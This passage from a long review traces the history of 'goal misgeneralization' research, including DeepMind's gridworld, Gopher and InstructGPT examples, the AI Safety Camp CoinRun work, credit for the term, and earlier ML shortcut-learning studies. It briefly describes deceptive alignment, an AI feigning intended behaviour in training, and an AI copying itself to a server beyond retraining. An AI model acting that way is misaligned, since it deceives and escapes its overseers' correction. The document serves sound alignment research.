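| Training, better | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Training, worse | 3 | 1 | 1 | −11 | 0 |
| Test, better | 3 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 5 |
| Test, worse | 6 | 0 | 4 | −18 | 14 |

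In the training pair, both sets of weights score the nonstop flight higher. In the test pair neither flight has a stop, so the shared weight of −5 on stops has no effect. The first set scores the cheap flight that leaves an hour late higher. The second set favors the flight that costs twice as much and leaves four hours late, because its weights on price and delay are positive.

A training pair with equal numbers of stops would almost certainly have exposed the problem. With b = 0, both inequalities hold only if the better flight has the shorter delay and costs between $200 and $300 more for each hour saved. Any other pair with equal stops rules out at least one of the two sets. One well-chosen example can fix the system, but someone has to think of it, and the system with the bad weights made no mistakes in training that would prompt anyone to look.

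The bad system also meets the new condition easily. It reads the features correctly and reliably books the flight it ranks highest, and changing two of its three weights would make it book the right flight.

In DeepMind's explanation for general readers, Shah and colleagues apply the same structure to deceptive alignment, as described in the 2019 paper. They point out that an advanced system that only pretends to do what its designers intend would behave in training just like one that does, so even a reward that favors only intended behavior could produce either system.

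### Shields, trees and a bad guide

In Monster Gridworld, an agent on a two-dimensional grid earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point each time one catches it. The agent can also pick up shields. If a monster catches an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear and the agent loses no points. A sensible agent therefore collects shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

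The agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are nearly always around, and then played episodes of 200 steps. It collected shields early on, as it should. But according to the video descriptions on Shah and colleagues' project website, it never switched completely to apples after the last monster had gone, and kept picking up large numbers of useless shields. A second agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps that gave it experience of a world without monsters, switched almost entirely to apples.

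This is similar in design to Matthew Barnett's game of keys and chests. In both, something useful only as a means to an end matters so much during training that the agent keeps collecting it when it no longer helps.

Tree Gridworld has no separate test phase. The agent lives on a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees, earns 1 point for each tree it chops down, and keeps learning in one episode that never ends. At each moment, its past experience counts as the training data and whatever it meets next is the test. The team did not release code for this environment, but *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) quotes the paper's rule for new trees. When there are n trees and n is less than ten, the probability that another one appears is

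r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

With nine trees standing, this comes to about 0.29 per step, or a new tree roughly every three and a half steps. With five it is 0.22, and with one it is 0.09. With none, the logarithm is zero and the rate falls to its minimum, so a new tree takes a million steps on average. Chopping the last tree cuts the rate of regrowth by a factor of nearly 90,000, whereas going from nine trees to one cuts it by a factor of a little more than three.

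To earn the most points in the long run, the agent should leave most of the trees standing. At first it chopped too slowly to find this out. It learned to chop as quickly as possible, nearly wiped out the trees, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually the trees grew back and it learned to chop sustainably. In their forum post about the paper, the DeepMind researchers pointed out that the mistake would have been permanent if the rule had been slightly different, so that trees never returned once they were extinct.

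They used this example to answer people who hoped a system that keeps learning would be immune. Such a system may do something irreversible before further training corrects it, such as copying itself to a server where nobody can train it. The post credits the point to "Evan", evidently Evan Hubinger.

The next example arose unplanned in earlier DeepMind work on cultural transmission. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. An expert bot that knew the order moved around in the same world until it disappeared at a random point in the episode, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues report that when an "anti-expert", which visits the spheres in a wrong order, took the expert's place, the agent followed it too and collected one penalty after another.

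The agent could observe its rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. Shah and colleagues report that it scored far worse than an agent that moves at random. An agent that had merely lost its skills should do about as badly as the random one. Doing much worse takes some competence, though in this case part of it came from the anti-expert.

The DeepMind team also repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same result as the camp team. The agent ran to the end of the level and stayed there without the coin until time ran out. Shah and colleagues report that when the coin was instead placed somewhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to get the coin wherever it was. A modest amount of variation in training evidently helped more here than in the camp team's cheese maze, though the two games are too different for a direct comparison.

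The project's website has both hand-picked and randomly selected videos of these agents, so readers can check whether the hand-picked ones are typical. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that they had released no code, so readers who want to experiment with Tree Gridworld have to rebuild it. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* describes a version built in 2024. It runs on the code that the camp team had published for its own games and trains agents with PPO, where DeepMind had used V-MPO. This version produced a working agent after about an hour of training but had not yet reproduced the overchopping.

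### "What's 6?"

The example outside reinforcement learning uses Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. The team prompted it with ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknown variables, such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asks the user for both values before answering. Gopher then had to do the same with new expressions.

A model doesn't change its parameters when it learns from examples in a prompt, so the two settings θ₁ and θ₂ don't strictly apply here. The ten dialogues take the place of the training data.

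When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right number of values. Shah and colleagues report that when there were no unknowns, Gopher still always asked at least one question before answering, such as "What's 6?" The intended goal was to work out the answer, asking only for missing values. Gopher's behavior fits the goal of asking at least one question and then working out the answer. Both goals are compatible with all ten dialogues, because every dialogue had at least one unknown.

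The mistake is harmless, and this example is the easiest to test against the definition. If Gopher is capable of pursuing the intended goal, adding one or two dialogues without unknowns to the prompt should stop the redundant questions.

The team was much less sure about InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how best to rob a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It seems to have learned to be informative and continued to be so when its designers would have wanted it to refuse.

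However, the people who rated answers during training were told to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims. If they would have rated the advice on robbery highly, the model was doing what its training rewarded, and the case is specification gaming. The DeepMind researchers asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that the ratings would have varied a lot between raters. The researchers then proposed asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the case is goal misgeneralization, and if not, it is specification gaming.

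Nobody can run this test on ratings that were never given. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) therefore treats it as speculative that wrong generalization, rather than a badly chosen reward, explains the answers. The DeepMind researchers expected such cases to become more common, since larger systems learn from more feedback than anyone can easily examine. The definition is limited because it assumes that the training feedback was correct, and people may disagree about whether human ratings are.

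### How much coaxing the examples needed

A paper that collects examples of a failure can make the failure look more common than it is. The forum page *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies* includes a question to the team about how hard the examples had been to find and whether they had taken much "coaxing". Rohin Shah replied that the anti-expert and InstructGPT cases had taken none. He answered from memory about the others and warned that he probably had some details wrong.

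Monster Gridworld took a fair amount of work. From the start, the team wanted an agent that would overvalue shields. At first the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. At another point the agent wandered almost at random, perhaps because apples and shields were so close together that planning a route was pointless. Shah thought the team had probably fixed this by spreading the apples and shields out.

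Tree Gridworld was originally meant to be the same game for an agent that never stops learning. The team couldn't find an algorithm that worked, and the agent typically didn't even learn to pick up shields. After quite a while, they realized they could drop the shields and show a similar problem with trees alone. The Gopher example, which worked immediately, came from the idea that a model might come to value gathering information for its own sake if a task always required it.

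Other ideas never worked well enough to publish. The team suspected that a language model that summarized news articles might learn that stating facts about the world is important, and would then invent facts when it summarized essays that had none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but Shah wrote that the general impression was that "it does weird stuff" rather than that it was competently pursuing a wrong goal.

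Some of this tuning was reasonable. An agent that wanders at random can't show goal misgeneralization under anyone's definition, so the team needed a competent agent before it could learn anything about goals. Speeding up the monsters is harder to justify, because it removed a good strategy that didn't involve shields. The gridworlds show that the failure can happen but give almost no evidence of how often it does. The anti-expert case is better evidence of frequency, because although researchers chose the misleading test, nobody designed the training to produce an agent that would fail it.

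One reader concluded that systems in strange circumstances can go wrong while staying surprisingly competent, but usually don't. Shah agreed about the systems of 2022 but did not expect the conclusion to hold for later ones, because he thought they would become more general and competent.

### The objection that these are failures of capability

Another reader found the examples unconvincing as evidence for rebellious or deceptive AI, because they looked like failures of capability. The reader thought the anti-expert agent's failure was unsurprising, since its surroundings suddenly changed and it had no way to adapt. The tree-chopping agent could adapt and did, making one mistake that was unavoidable for a simple learner but that a more sophisticated system might have anticipated. The reader also thought it awkward to speak of a language model's goals at all, and attributed Gopher's redundant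 question to faulty pattern-matching.

The last point doesn't really count against the paper, because a goal in the paper's sense only describes behavior. "Faulty pattern-matching" could correctly explain how Gopher came to behave consistently with the wrong goal. The rest of the objection is more serious, because the DeepMind definition only applies if the model is capable, meaning that it could quickly learn to do what its designers intended.

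Monster Gridworld clearly meets the definition. Picking up an apple takes the same skills as picking up a shield, and the agent trained on longer episodes shows that the network can learn to switch from shields to apples. The agent also collected some apples, however, so "it collects shields" is only approximately right.

CoinRun qualifies for a similar reason. An agent that can get past every obstacle to the end of the level can also reach most of the places where a coin might be.

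The anti-expert case is harder to classify. With a misleading guide, the agent can achieve the intended goal only by noticing the penalties, abandoning the guide, and finding the right order by trial and error. It had some practice in managing alone, because the expert sometimes disappeared during training, but by then the agent had usually seen at least part of the order. Videos of it skillfully following the wrong bot don't show whether a little tuning would give it the missing skill, which would have to be tested. The example meets the team's criterion of visibly retained capabilities, but it may not meet the definition.

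Tree Gridworld is the weakest of the examples involving agents. Before the trees began to run out, the agent had never had a reason to chop fewer of them and had no experience of how scarcity affects regrowth. It then took a long time to learn. The reader reasonably treated this as a lack of foresight, though the slow learning isn't conclusive, because an agent with no trees gets hardly any feedback and would learn slowly whatever its capabilities.

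One way to separate these cases is to ask what would fix each failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a system that plans with an internal model of how its actions change the world. If the system fails because that model is inaccurate, a better model should help, but if it is pursuing the wrong goal, the usual improvements may do nothing or make matters worse. An agent that navigated better in Monster Gridworld would collect even more shields, while one that forecast better in Tree Gridworld would leave some trees standing, because its long-run reward depends on them. By this standard, the Monster Gridworld failure is one of goals and the Tree Gridworld failure is mostly one of capability.

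*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes the more general point that wrong goals and failures of capability are often hard to tell apart. It accepts the distinction in the abstract but argues that, in real settings, a wrong goal may often cause a failure of capability too. To that extent, companies are unlikely to deploy systems with badly wrong goals, since these would visibly not work. This is somewhat reassuring about systems that fail where their developers can see it, but less so about the anti-expert agent, which did about as well as the expert as long as it had a good expert to follow.

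### What the paper cites, and what it leaves out

Shah and colleagues cite only one source for inner alignment, the 2019 paper on learned optimization, and describe mesa-optimization as "a type of goal misgeneralization". Taken literally, that is wrong, because a mesa-optimizer can have the right objective, as Langosco and colleagues had pointed out three months earlier. Shah and colleagues presumably meant that a mesa-optimizer competently pursuing the wrong objective is one case of goal misgeneralization, which is true under their definition.

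The phrase also reverses the historical order, because readers of the DeepMind paper learn the general idea first and then the older one as a special case.

The paper's reference list includes several forum posts, but none by Barnett, Vladimir Mikulik or Eliezer Yudkowsky. The paper describes the game of keys and chests and credits it only to the camp team, although that team had credited Barnett with the idea.

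There are decent reasons not to call this an omission. Researchers normally cite the people who ran an experiment, and readers can find Barnett's name in the camp team's paper. Mikulik co-wrote the 2019 paper, which already contained the distinction. Yudkowsky wrote about powerful optimizers, while the DeepMind definition also applies to systems that optimize nothing. The paper was meant to present a definition and examples, not a history of the idea.

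On the other hand, the paper cites other forum posts, so the team can't have left these out on the principle that forum posts don't count. Space wasn't a problem in a preprint either. Shah had taken part in the forum discussions since 2019 and knew this literature unusually well. And the paper's distinction between a model's capabilities and the goal its behavior fits is essentially Mikulik's two axes with better definitions.

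Leaving out Yudkowsky is fine in a paper of this kind. Leaving out *2-D Robustness* is a small lapse, since the paper depends on its distinction, but the 2019 citation gives most of the credit due. Barnett has the best complaint, because the paper describes a game he designed and the works it cites for that game are all by other people. Another reference would have added only one line. Nothing suggests that Monster Gridworld was copied from him, but its resemblance to his game is another reason to have mentioned it.

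*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses the same game to explain goal misgeneralization, with the chests now called boxes. It correctly describes the design, including the reversal in the numbers of keys and boxes between training and testing, and attributes it to Langosco and his co-authors. They did run the experiment, but a reader has to open the ICML paper to learn that someone else had proposed it.

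## How the two teams divided the name, the definition and the claim to be first

Rohin Shah contributed to both 2022 papers. He advised the AI Safety Camp team during its 2021 experiments and led the DeepMind paper the following year. The dated versions of the two teams' texts show that the AI Safety Camp team, whose paper came first, took the name "goal misgeneralization" from the DeepMind paper.

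### Where the name came from

The verb "misgeneralize" was in use before the name "goal misgeneralization". In the 2021 preprint, Langosco and Sharkey's team wrote that models "tend to misgeneralize" because they learn spurious correlations, meaning features that accompany the right answer in training but not elsewhere. The team used the verb there for every kind of bad generalization, including when an agent just gets stuck.

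The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came closer to the later term in *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a call for research proposals written with input from Beth Barnes. He listed "competent misgeneralization" among three risks that could get worse as systems become more capable. He worried that policies might "competently misgeneralize" and have large unintended effects, for example if a system's model of rewards, values or ethics generalized less well than its other abilities. He cited the camp team's preprint for this.

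Steinhardt also cites a paper from August 2021, so he can't have finished the call before then. He refers to the preprint as "Koch et al.", the 2021 author order, which suggests he wrote before the team put Langosco first for the conference. Steinhardt's phrase lacks only the word "goal". Shah may have had that phrase in mind, or he may have started from the ordinary verb. Steinhardt later gave feedback on the DeepMind paper, but that doesn't show where its title came from.

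At ICML in July 2022, Langosco and colleagues introduced the term with "We call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization" and named no source. They thanked Shah only for guidance and feedback, and their reference list omits the DeepMind paper. Anyone who reads only the proceedings will naturally assume the camp team invented the name.

Langosco and Sharkey's team corrected this in its September revision, which cites the DeepMind paper on the first page and thanks Shah "for proposing the term". The reference entry is marked "Forthcoming" but already has the full title and all seven authors in their final order, so the DeepMind manuscript was probably well advanced a month before it came out.

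Shah and colleagues also write "we call" when they use the name in their conclusion, and don't say which of them thought of it. The best evidence of who did is the thanks in the September revision, because they name one person and were written by people who had no reason to give the credit away.

| Date | Text | Name for the failure | Credit for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Camp team's preprint | Objective robustness failure | Evan Hubinger |
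| August 2021 or later | Steinhardt | Competent misgeneralization | None, but cites the preprint for the problem |
| July 2022 | ICML proceedings | Goal misgeneralization | None |
| September 2022 | Camp team's revised preprint | Goal misgeneralization | Shah, and the forthcoming DeepMind paper |
| October 2022 | DeepMind's preprint | Goal misgeneralization | None |

The camp team adopted the new name sometime between its workshop poster of 23 July 2021 and the conference a year later. Shah could have suggested it at any time before that.

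### Why the team dropped "objective robustness"

The team had never been fully happy with the term "objective robustness", and in 2021 it asked forum readers for alternatives. In the conference paper, Langosco and colleagues mention that an earlier public version used the old term, but they don't explain why they changed it.

The new name has some obvious advantages. "Objective robustness" names a desirable property, so writers had to add "failure" whenever they meant the problem. "Objective" could also mean either the training objective or the one the agent had learned. And "goal misgeneralization" pairs well with "capability generalization failure".

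The word "goal" is also ambiguous, though. In reinforcement learning, it often means a particular state that the agent has to reach, such as a square in a maze. Langosco and colleagues added a footnote to explain that they meant goal-directed behavior more broadly.

Changing the term from "objective robustness", a good property, to "goal misgeneralization", a failure, also reversed the meaning of at least two sentences in the proceedings that weren't rewritten to match. In 2021, Langosco and Sharkey's team wrote that objective robustness is a distinct problem because "it may still fail even if the reward function is perfectly specified". The 2022 version changes only the subject, to goal misgeneralization, so it now describes a failure that "may still fail". Elsewhere, Langosco and colleagues recommend a training method because it might "increase goal misgeneralization", when they clearly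 mean "reduce".

These slips look like the result of a search-and-replace. If so, the team changed the name after drafting much of the conference paper, which would fit with Shah proposing it late. A rushed change might also explain why the credit for the name was missing in July, though the team did thank Shah for other help.

### What each team credits to the other

The DeepMind team cites the camp team prominently. In their introduction, Shah and colleagues cite the 2019 paper on learned optimization and the camp team's ICML paper for the idea that a system can pursue an unintended goal even when its specification is correct. In their related-work section, they write that the camp team provides "empirical demonstrations" in three game environments and that their own work "complements theirs". They don't call the camp team's demonstrations the first, but they list them under existing examples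 and claim no earlier ones of their own. The DeepMind researchers also acknowledged earlier examples in the title of their forum post about the paper, *More examples of goal misgeneralization*.

The DeepMind team repeated the CoinRun experiment, which supports the camp team's result more strongly than citing it would. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm, V-MPO instead of PPO, and drew their training levels from a pool of nearly 100 million, about a thousand times the camp team's usual number. The agent still ignored the coin, so more levels evidently don't help if the coin is in the same place in all of them.

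The camp team's results had left open whether the coin slightly attracted their agent. In their repetition, Shah and colleagues tested their own agent with visible and invisible coins over 1,000 episodes. It earned nearly the same reward either way, so they concluded that it was only running into coins by accident.

The DeepMind paper does not mention in its related-work section or acknowledgements that Shah had advised the camp team. The acknowledgements name six people who gave feedback, none of them from the camp team. A reader could easily think that two unconnected groups had arrived at the same concept. The CoinRun results are reasonably independent, since each team trained its own agents. But Shah helped to shape how both teams thought about the problem, so they did not arrive at the concept independently.

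### Whether the papers were concurrent

Researchers call two papers concurrent if neither team could reasonably have built on the other's results. The camp team's preprint came out in May 2021, sixteen months before the DeepMind preprint of 4 October 2022. The camp team's later conference paper also came out before the DeepMind preprint, by about two and a half months.

Conferences need a rule for concurrent papers, because reviewers may otherwise mark down a paper for overlapping with one its authors had no time to read. ICML's instructions to reviewers excused authors from citing papers made public within a month of the submission deadline. The rule didn't formally apply to the DeepMind preprint, which was not an ICML submission, but by that standard neither version of the camp team's paper was recent enough to count as concurrent. The DeepMind team didn't need the excuse in any case, because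 it had cited the camp team's paper.

The gap looks smaller in the DeepMind reference list than it was, because Shah and colleagues cite only the conference version, as is normal once a paper has been published. A reader who compares the dates will see July 2022 and October 2022, and may not realize that the main experiments had been public since spring 2021.

"Concurrent" fairly describes the writing of the two 2022 papers, but not the experiments. The camp team was using Shah's term by July and could cite his team's finished title by September, so the two groups were probably revising their papers at the same time. But the camp team had already shown an agent running past the coin in 2021, and Shah had commented publicly on the result.

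### Who can claim to have been first

The camp team has the best claim to the first deliberate demonstrations under any of these names, and the DeepMind team doesn't dispute it. Shah and colleagues instead say they "apply the lens of goal misgeneralization for the first time" in two areas. One is distribution shift caused by an agent's own actions, such as killing all the monsters or chopping down all the trees. The other is learning from a few examples in a prompt without reinforcement learning, as Gopher did with arithmetic dialogues.

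These claims are compatible with the camp team's. In the ICML paper, Langosco and colleagues mention self-caused shift, noting that an agent's training distribution changes whenever online learning updates its policy. They offered this as a reason to care about robustness in general and didn't run experiments on it, whereas the DeepMind team did.

Shah and colleagues also list "two examples found 'in the wild'" among the differences between their work and the camp team's. This is a little generous, because only one of the two is clear. They head the section on the other, InstructGPT, "Possible example" and write in a footnote that it is still unclear whether the case qualifies.

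Other people at DeepMind had found the agent that follows a misleading guide. Shah and colleagues thank Ed Hughes, who had worked on the agent, for telling them about it. The researchers who built it had already suggested fixing the problem by training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn whom to copy. The InstructGPT answer about robbing a grocery store likewise comes from a paper by that model's developers. In both cases, Shah's team diagnosed failures that others had observed. That is still useful, because a general concept should make sense of failures that people came across for other reasons.

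The DeepMind team has the strongest claim to extending the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Its Gopher example involves no reward, and its flight-booking system doesn't use a neural network. But Steinhardt had already called for research measuring robustness in any task that produces coherent behavior, and his examples included text and image generation as well as reinforcement learning and robotics. He also pointed out that a reward model, a system trained to predict human approval, could misgeneralize.

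Neither team has sole claim to the definition, because each published a different one. The camp team's was the first formal definition, and David Krueger proposed it. Shah and colleagues' definition is broader and also requires the model to be capable of the intended goal.

Shah and colleagues write that they based the account of capability in that extra condition on a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues at OpenAI about language models that write code. Steinhardt cites the same paper when discussing what he calls intent misalignment, in which a model gives a bad answer although it understands the request and could give a better answer. In his example, a coding assistant writes a correct function when the surrounding code looks professional and a buggy one when it looks like a beginner's.

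Shah and colleagues allow a little further training when they judge whether a model is capable of a task. But Steinhardt doesn't accept improvement after training on the task's own data as evidence of misalignment, presumably because that training may have taught the model a new skill. When it is unclear whether training revealed a skill or taught it, two researchers could apply the DeepMind definition to the same model and disagree.

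Steinhardt ranks knowledge about a risk in four steps: finding any example, investigating it systematically, learning whether it grows or shrinks with larger models and more data, and measuring that relationship precisely. The camp team took the first step in 2021 and part of the second when it varied the position of the coin. The DeepMind team mostly found examples in new settings. Shah and colleagues suggest estimating how often a feature that never changes in training leads to the failure when it changes later, and studying how the problem varies with scale. Neither team had done this by the end of 2022, so the claim to be first covers only showing that the failure exists, not how common it is.

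### Reactions to the credit

The camp team's forum post of June 2021 received five comments, and no commenter complained about credit. Shah welcomed the results. Hubinger, who had proposed the first maze experiment, commented only as a moderator, to note that he had added the post to the Alignment Forum. Matthew Barnett, who had designed the game of keys and chests, did not comment.

Their silence on this point is weak evidence about the later papers, because there was little to complain about in 2021, when jbkjr and Langosco had credited both Hubinger and Barnett for their proposals. The more debatable omissions came in 2022, when the camp team removed the sentence about its main inspiration and the DeepMind team listed Barnett's game among the camp team's environments without naming him.

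## Earlier machine learning research on the same kind of failure

Before anyone used the term "goal misgeneralization", machine learning researchers had published many examples of systems that learned the wrong thing from correct data. If some of these already showed the same failure, the forum writers owed credit to academic work, though they also deserved credit themselves. Under the two 2022 definitions, an older example counts only if the system stayed competent in the new situation, an observer can name the goal it pursued there, and its training feedback was correct.

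### Classifiers that learn the background

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" to mean a rule that works on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data of a different kind. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may fail to recognize a cow on a beach, because detecting grass was good enough in training.

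"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures of this kind easily, but it did no better than guessing when location no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned to rely on location and ignore what the shapes looked like.

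The labels were correct, and "sort by location" describes what the network learned. Its competence is harder to judge, because a network that sorts by location and one that has stopped working altogether would both score no better than guessing. The CoinRun agent's competence is easier to judge because an observer can watch it get past the obstacles.

Geirhos and colleagues recognized that something had generalized in these cases, which they described as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". Vladimir Mikulik had written something close to this on the forum the year before. But their category also includes specification gaming, where the mistake is in the reward. One of their examples is a program that paused Tetris so that it could never lose.

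In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a simple classifier to rely on a shortcut, to test whether explanations of a classifier's predictions help people notice such problems. They used features from an existing image network and 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal's color or pose. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards.

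"Detect snow" is an obvious goal to attribute to this classifier, and its training labels were correct. But DeepMind's condition that the model be capable of the intended task is hard to apply here, because the classifier was trained on only 20 photographs.

The same paper includes an example that the researchers did not set up on purpose. A text classifier learned to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94.0 percent right on held-out posts, but only 57.3 percent on websites about the same two subjects. The posts contained giveaways such as headers and authors' names. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of these and retrained the classifier, it did worse on the posts (88.6 percent) and better on the websites (69.0 percent). The original classifier's low accuracy on the websites was probably a capability failure, because the websites had few such giveaways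 to detect, whereas the wolf classifier could still detect snow.

### Equally good in training, different afterwards

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when many models do equally well on the training task. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test images, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was almost no help in predicting how it would compare with the others on the pixelated ones.

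Their epidemic example shows why correct data may not be enough to predict what happens later. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference. A one-day illness with β = 1.3 and a twenty-day illness with β = 0.35 both grow at a rate of 0.3 per day. But at the peak, about 3 percent of the population is infected in the first case and about 58 percent in the second.

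Underspecification easily passes the test of correct feedback. The pixelated-image experiment fails the other two tests, because a classifier that is wrong four times out of five has lost most of its skill and no goal explains its answers. The paper's language models come closer to passing them. They scored similarly at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the correlation between their associations of jobs with women and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. An observer can identify that shortcut, but it can hardly be called a goal.

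The training data in CoinRun was also consistent with more than one goal, but the camp team got the same behavior with every seed, so the agent's inductive biases evidently favored reaching the end of the level.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failures, in which a model has to use the wrong feature to get the best possible score in training. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that isn't in the photograph. If it does, a classifier that uses the ink will beat one that looks only at the skin. CoinRun is a case of underspecification, because going for the coin would have scored just as well in training as going for the end of the level.

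### Drivers that copy themselves

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found that giving such a system more information can make it perform worse. They give the hypothetical example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it drives badly. The same network trained with the dashboard covered has to use the pedestrians in the image to decide when to brake, and it drives well.

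de Haan and colleagues gave networks access to the expert's previous action. In Atari games, this was a small number on the screen. In Pong, a network given the number predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than one without it, but earned less reward when it played. They also reproduce an earlier group's results from a driving simulation. A network given the car's past path predicted the expert better than one without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with the other's 3.4, with wide error ranges.

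*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the Atari experiments used simplified environments and added the misleading signal deliberately. Its own experiments study systems that infer the previous action from a series of observations and repeat it.

Causal confusion is the closest of these precedents, because the systems act in a world and their training data are correct. A car that steers well but won't brake has also kept part of its skill. The comparison is weaker on goals, because the car is repeating its last action, and under the ICML definition a simple rule explains that better than any goal would.

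De Haan and colleagues' proposed remedy was to train a single network to contain a separate policy for every possible set of causes, or 2ⁿ policies for n features. They then used trial runs or questions to an expert to find the right policy, and needed far fewer questions than the standard method. This is relevant to whether these systems were capable of the intended task, because the correct behavior was easy to bring out, but only in a network built for this purpose.

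This kind of confusion can also affect a learned reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study that trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of robot trajectories. In all three tasks, the models picked up the wrong causes even when trained on many comparisons.

### Many rewards for one behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of rewards that would make a given policy optimal. This set always contains more than one reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the problem to Russell's 1998 work.

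Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the central theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, γ is the discount factor, and P_a and P_π give the probabilities of moving between states under action a and under the policy. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state. The condition therefore means that no other action would lead to a higher expected total than the one the policy picks.

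Suppose an agent can go directly to any of three rooms and always goes to room C. The theorem then requires only that C's reward be at least as high as A's and B's. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C fit, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and 2, or 0 for all three.

Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two kinds. Some rewards differ only in their units or by a constant. No experiment can tell them apart, but this hardly matters because they lead to the same behavior everywhere. (A reward of 0 everywhere also fits any behavior.) Other differences would show up in a different environment. If someone locks room C, the agent's next choice shows whether it prefers A or B. If the experimenter can choose any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically.

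In 2021, Langosco and Sharkey's team applied this to the agent itself. An agent in training sees a history of situations and rewards, and many reward functions fit that history. Moving the coin in a few levels plays the same role as locking room C. The inverse reinforcement learning papers therefore supply much of the theory behind goal misgeneralization, including one remedy, but they don't demonstrate the failure. The agents they study behave optimally, and only the observer may be wrong about the goal.

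### Evolution as a search for rewards

The 2010 article by Singh and colleagues treats evolution as an optimization problem. An agent lives in an environment E drawn from some range of environments, learns from a built-in reward r, and produces a life history h. A fitness function F scores that history. The best reward is

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

where the average is over environments and lives. This has the same two levels as the equations for mesa-optimization, which came out nine years later.

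Singh and colleagues wanted to explain why animals are curious. Hungry rats, for example, will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross electrified grids to do so. The researchers proposed that evolution made exploring rewarding in itself because it generally helped animals reproduce. From two computer experiments, they concluded that there is no sharp line between rewards for exploring and rewards for things like food, because they differ only in how directly they serve fitness.

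Their agents can be competent, and the agents' goals are known because someone wrote the reward down. But the search selects the reward that works best across the same range of environments the agent will operate in. The environments don't then change in a way that makes the proxy harmful, so this isn't a demonstration of goal misgeneralization either. The article also mentions other researchers who had already used evolutionary search to find rewards.

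### What the classifiers do to the claim of being first

The DeepMind paper has an appendix on image classifiers, in which Shah and colleagues write that spurious correlations "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". They list the wolf classifier and three others:

- A skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.
- A pneumonia classifier partly learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from.
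- A system that supposedly detected criminals from their faces may have detected whether they were smiling. (Shah and colleagues say they don't endorse this research.)

All four date from 2016 to 2018. If they count as examples of the failure, the camp team was wrong to write in 2021 that, to its knowledge, nobody had demonstrated it before, because Ribeiro and colleagues had done so five years earlier, a month before Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on daemons.

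The appendix applies the concept rather loosely. It lists "image feature detection" as the retained capability for all four examples, but almost any image classifier has that capability. By that standard, the classifier that misses a cow on a beach has the goal of detecting grass. Yet Langosco and Sharkey's team used the same cow to illustrate an ordinary robustness problem, which they contrasted with the one they wanted to study. Shah and colleagues also mention a study of skin markings that D'Amour and colleagues classify as a structural failure. If using the markings earns the best training score, the training setup favors the wrong rule, and it is doubtful that the feedback was correct.

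The narrower claim by Langosco and colleagues, which covers only deep reinforcement learning, avoids most of this. They worried that skill and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, and the classifiers support that worry, which is a good reason for the limit. The limit also excludes causal confusion, because those systems learned by imitation. Refuting the narrower claim would require an earlier agent that trained on a correct reward, kept its skills in a new situation, and used them to pursue a proxy. None of the older work described here includes one. But if DeepMind's reading of the classifiers is right, the unlimited claim in the ICML paper's abstract is too broad.

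### A dangerous subset or a new name

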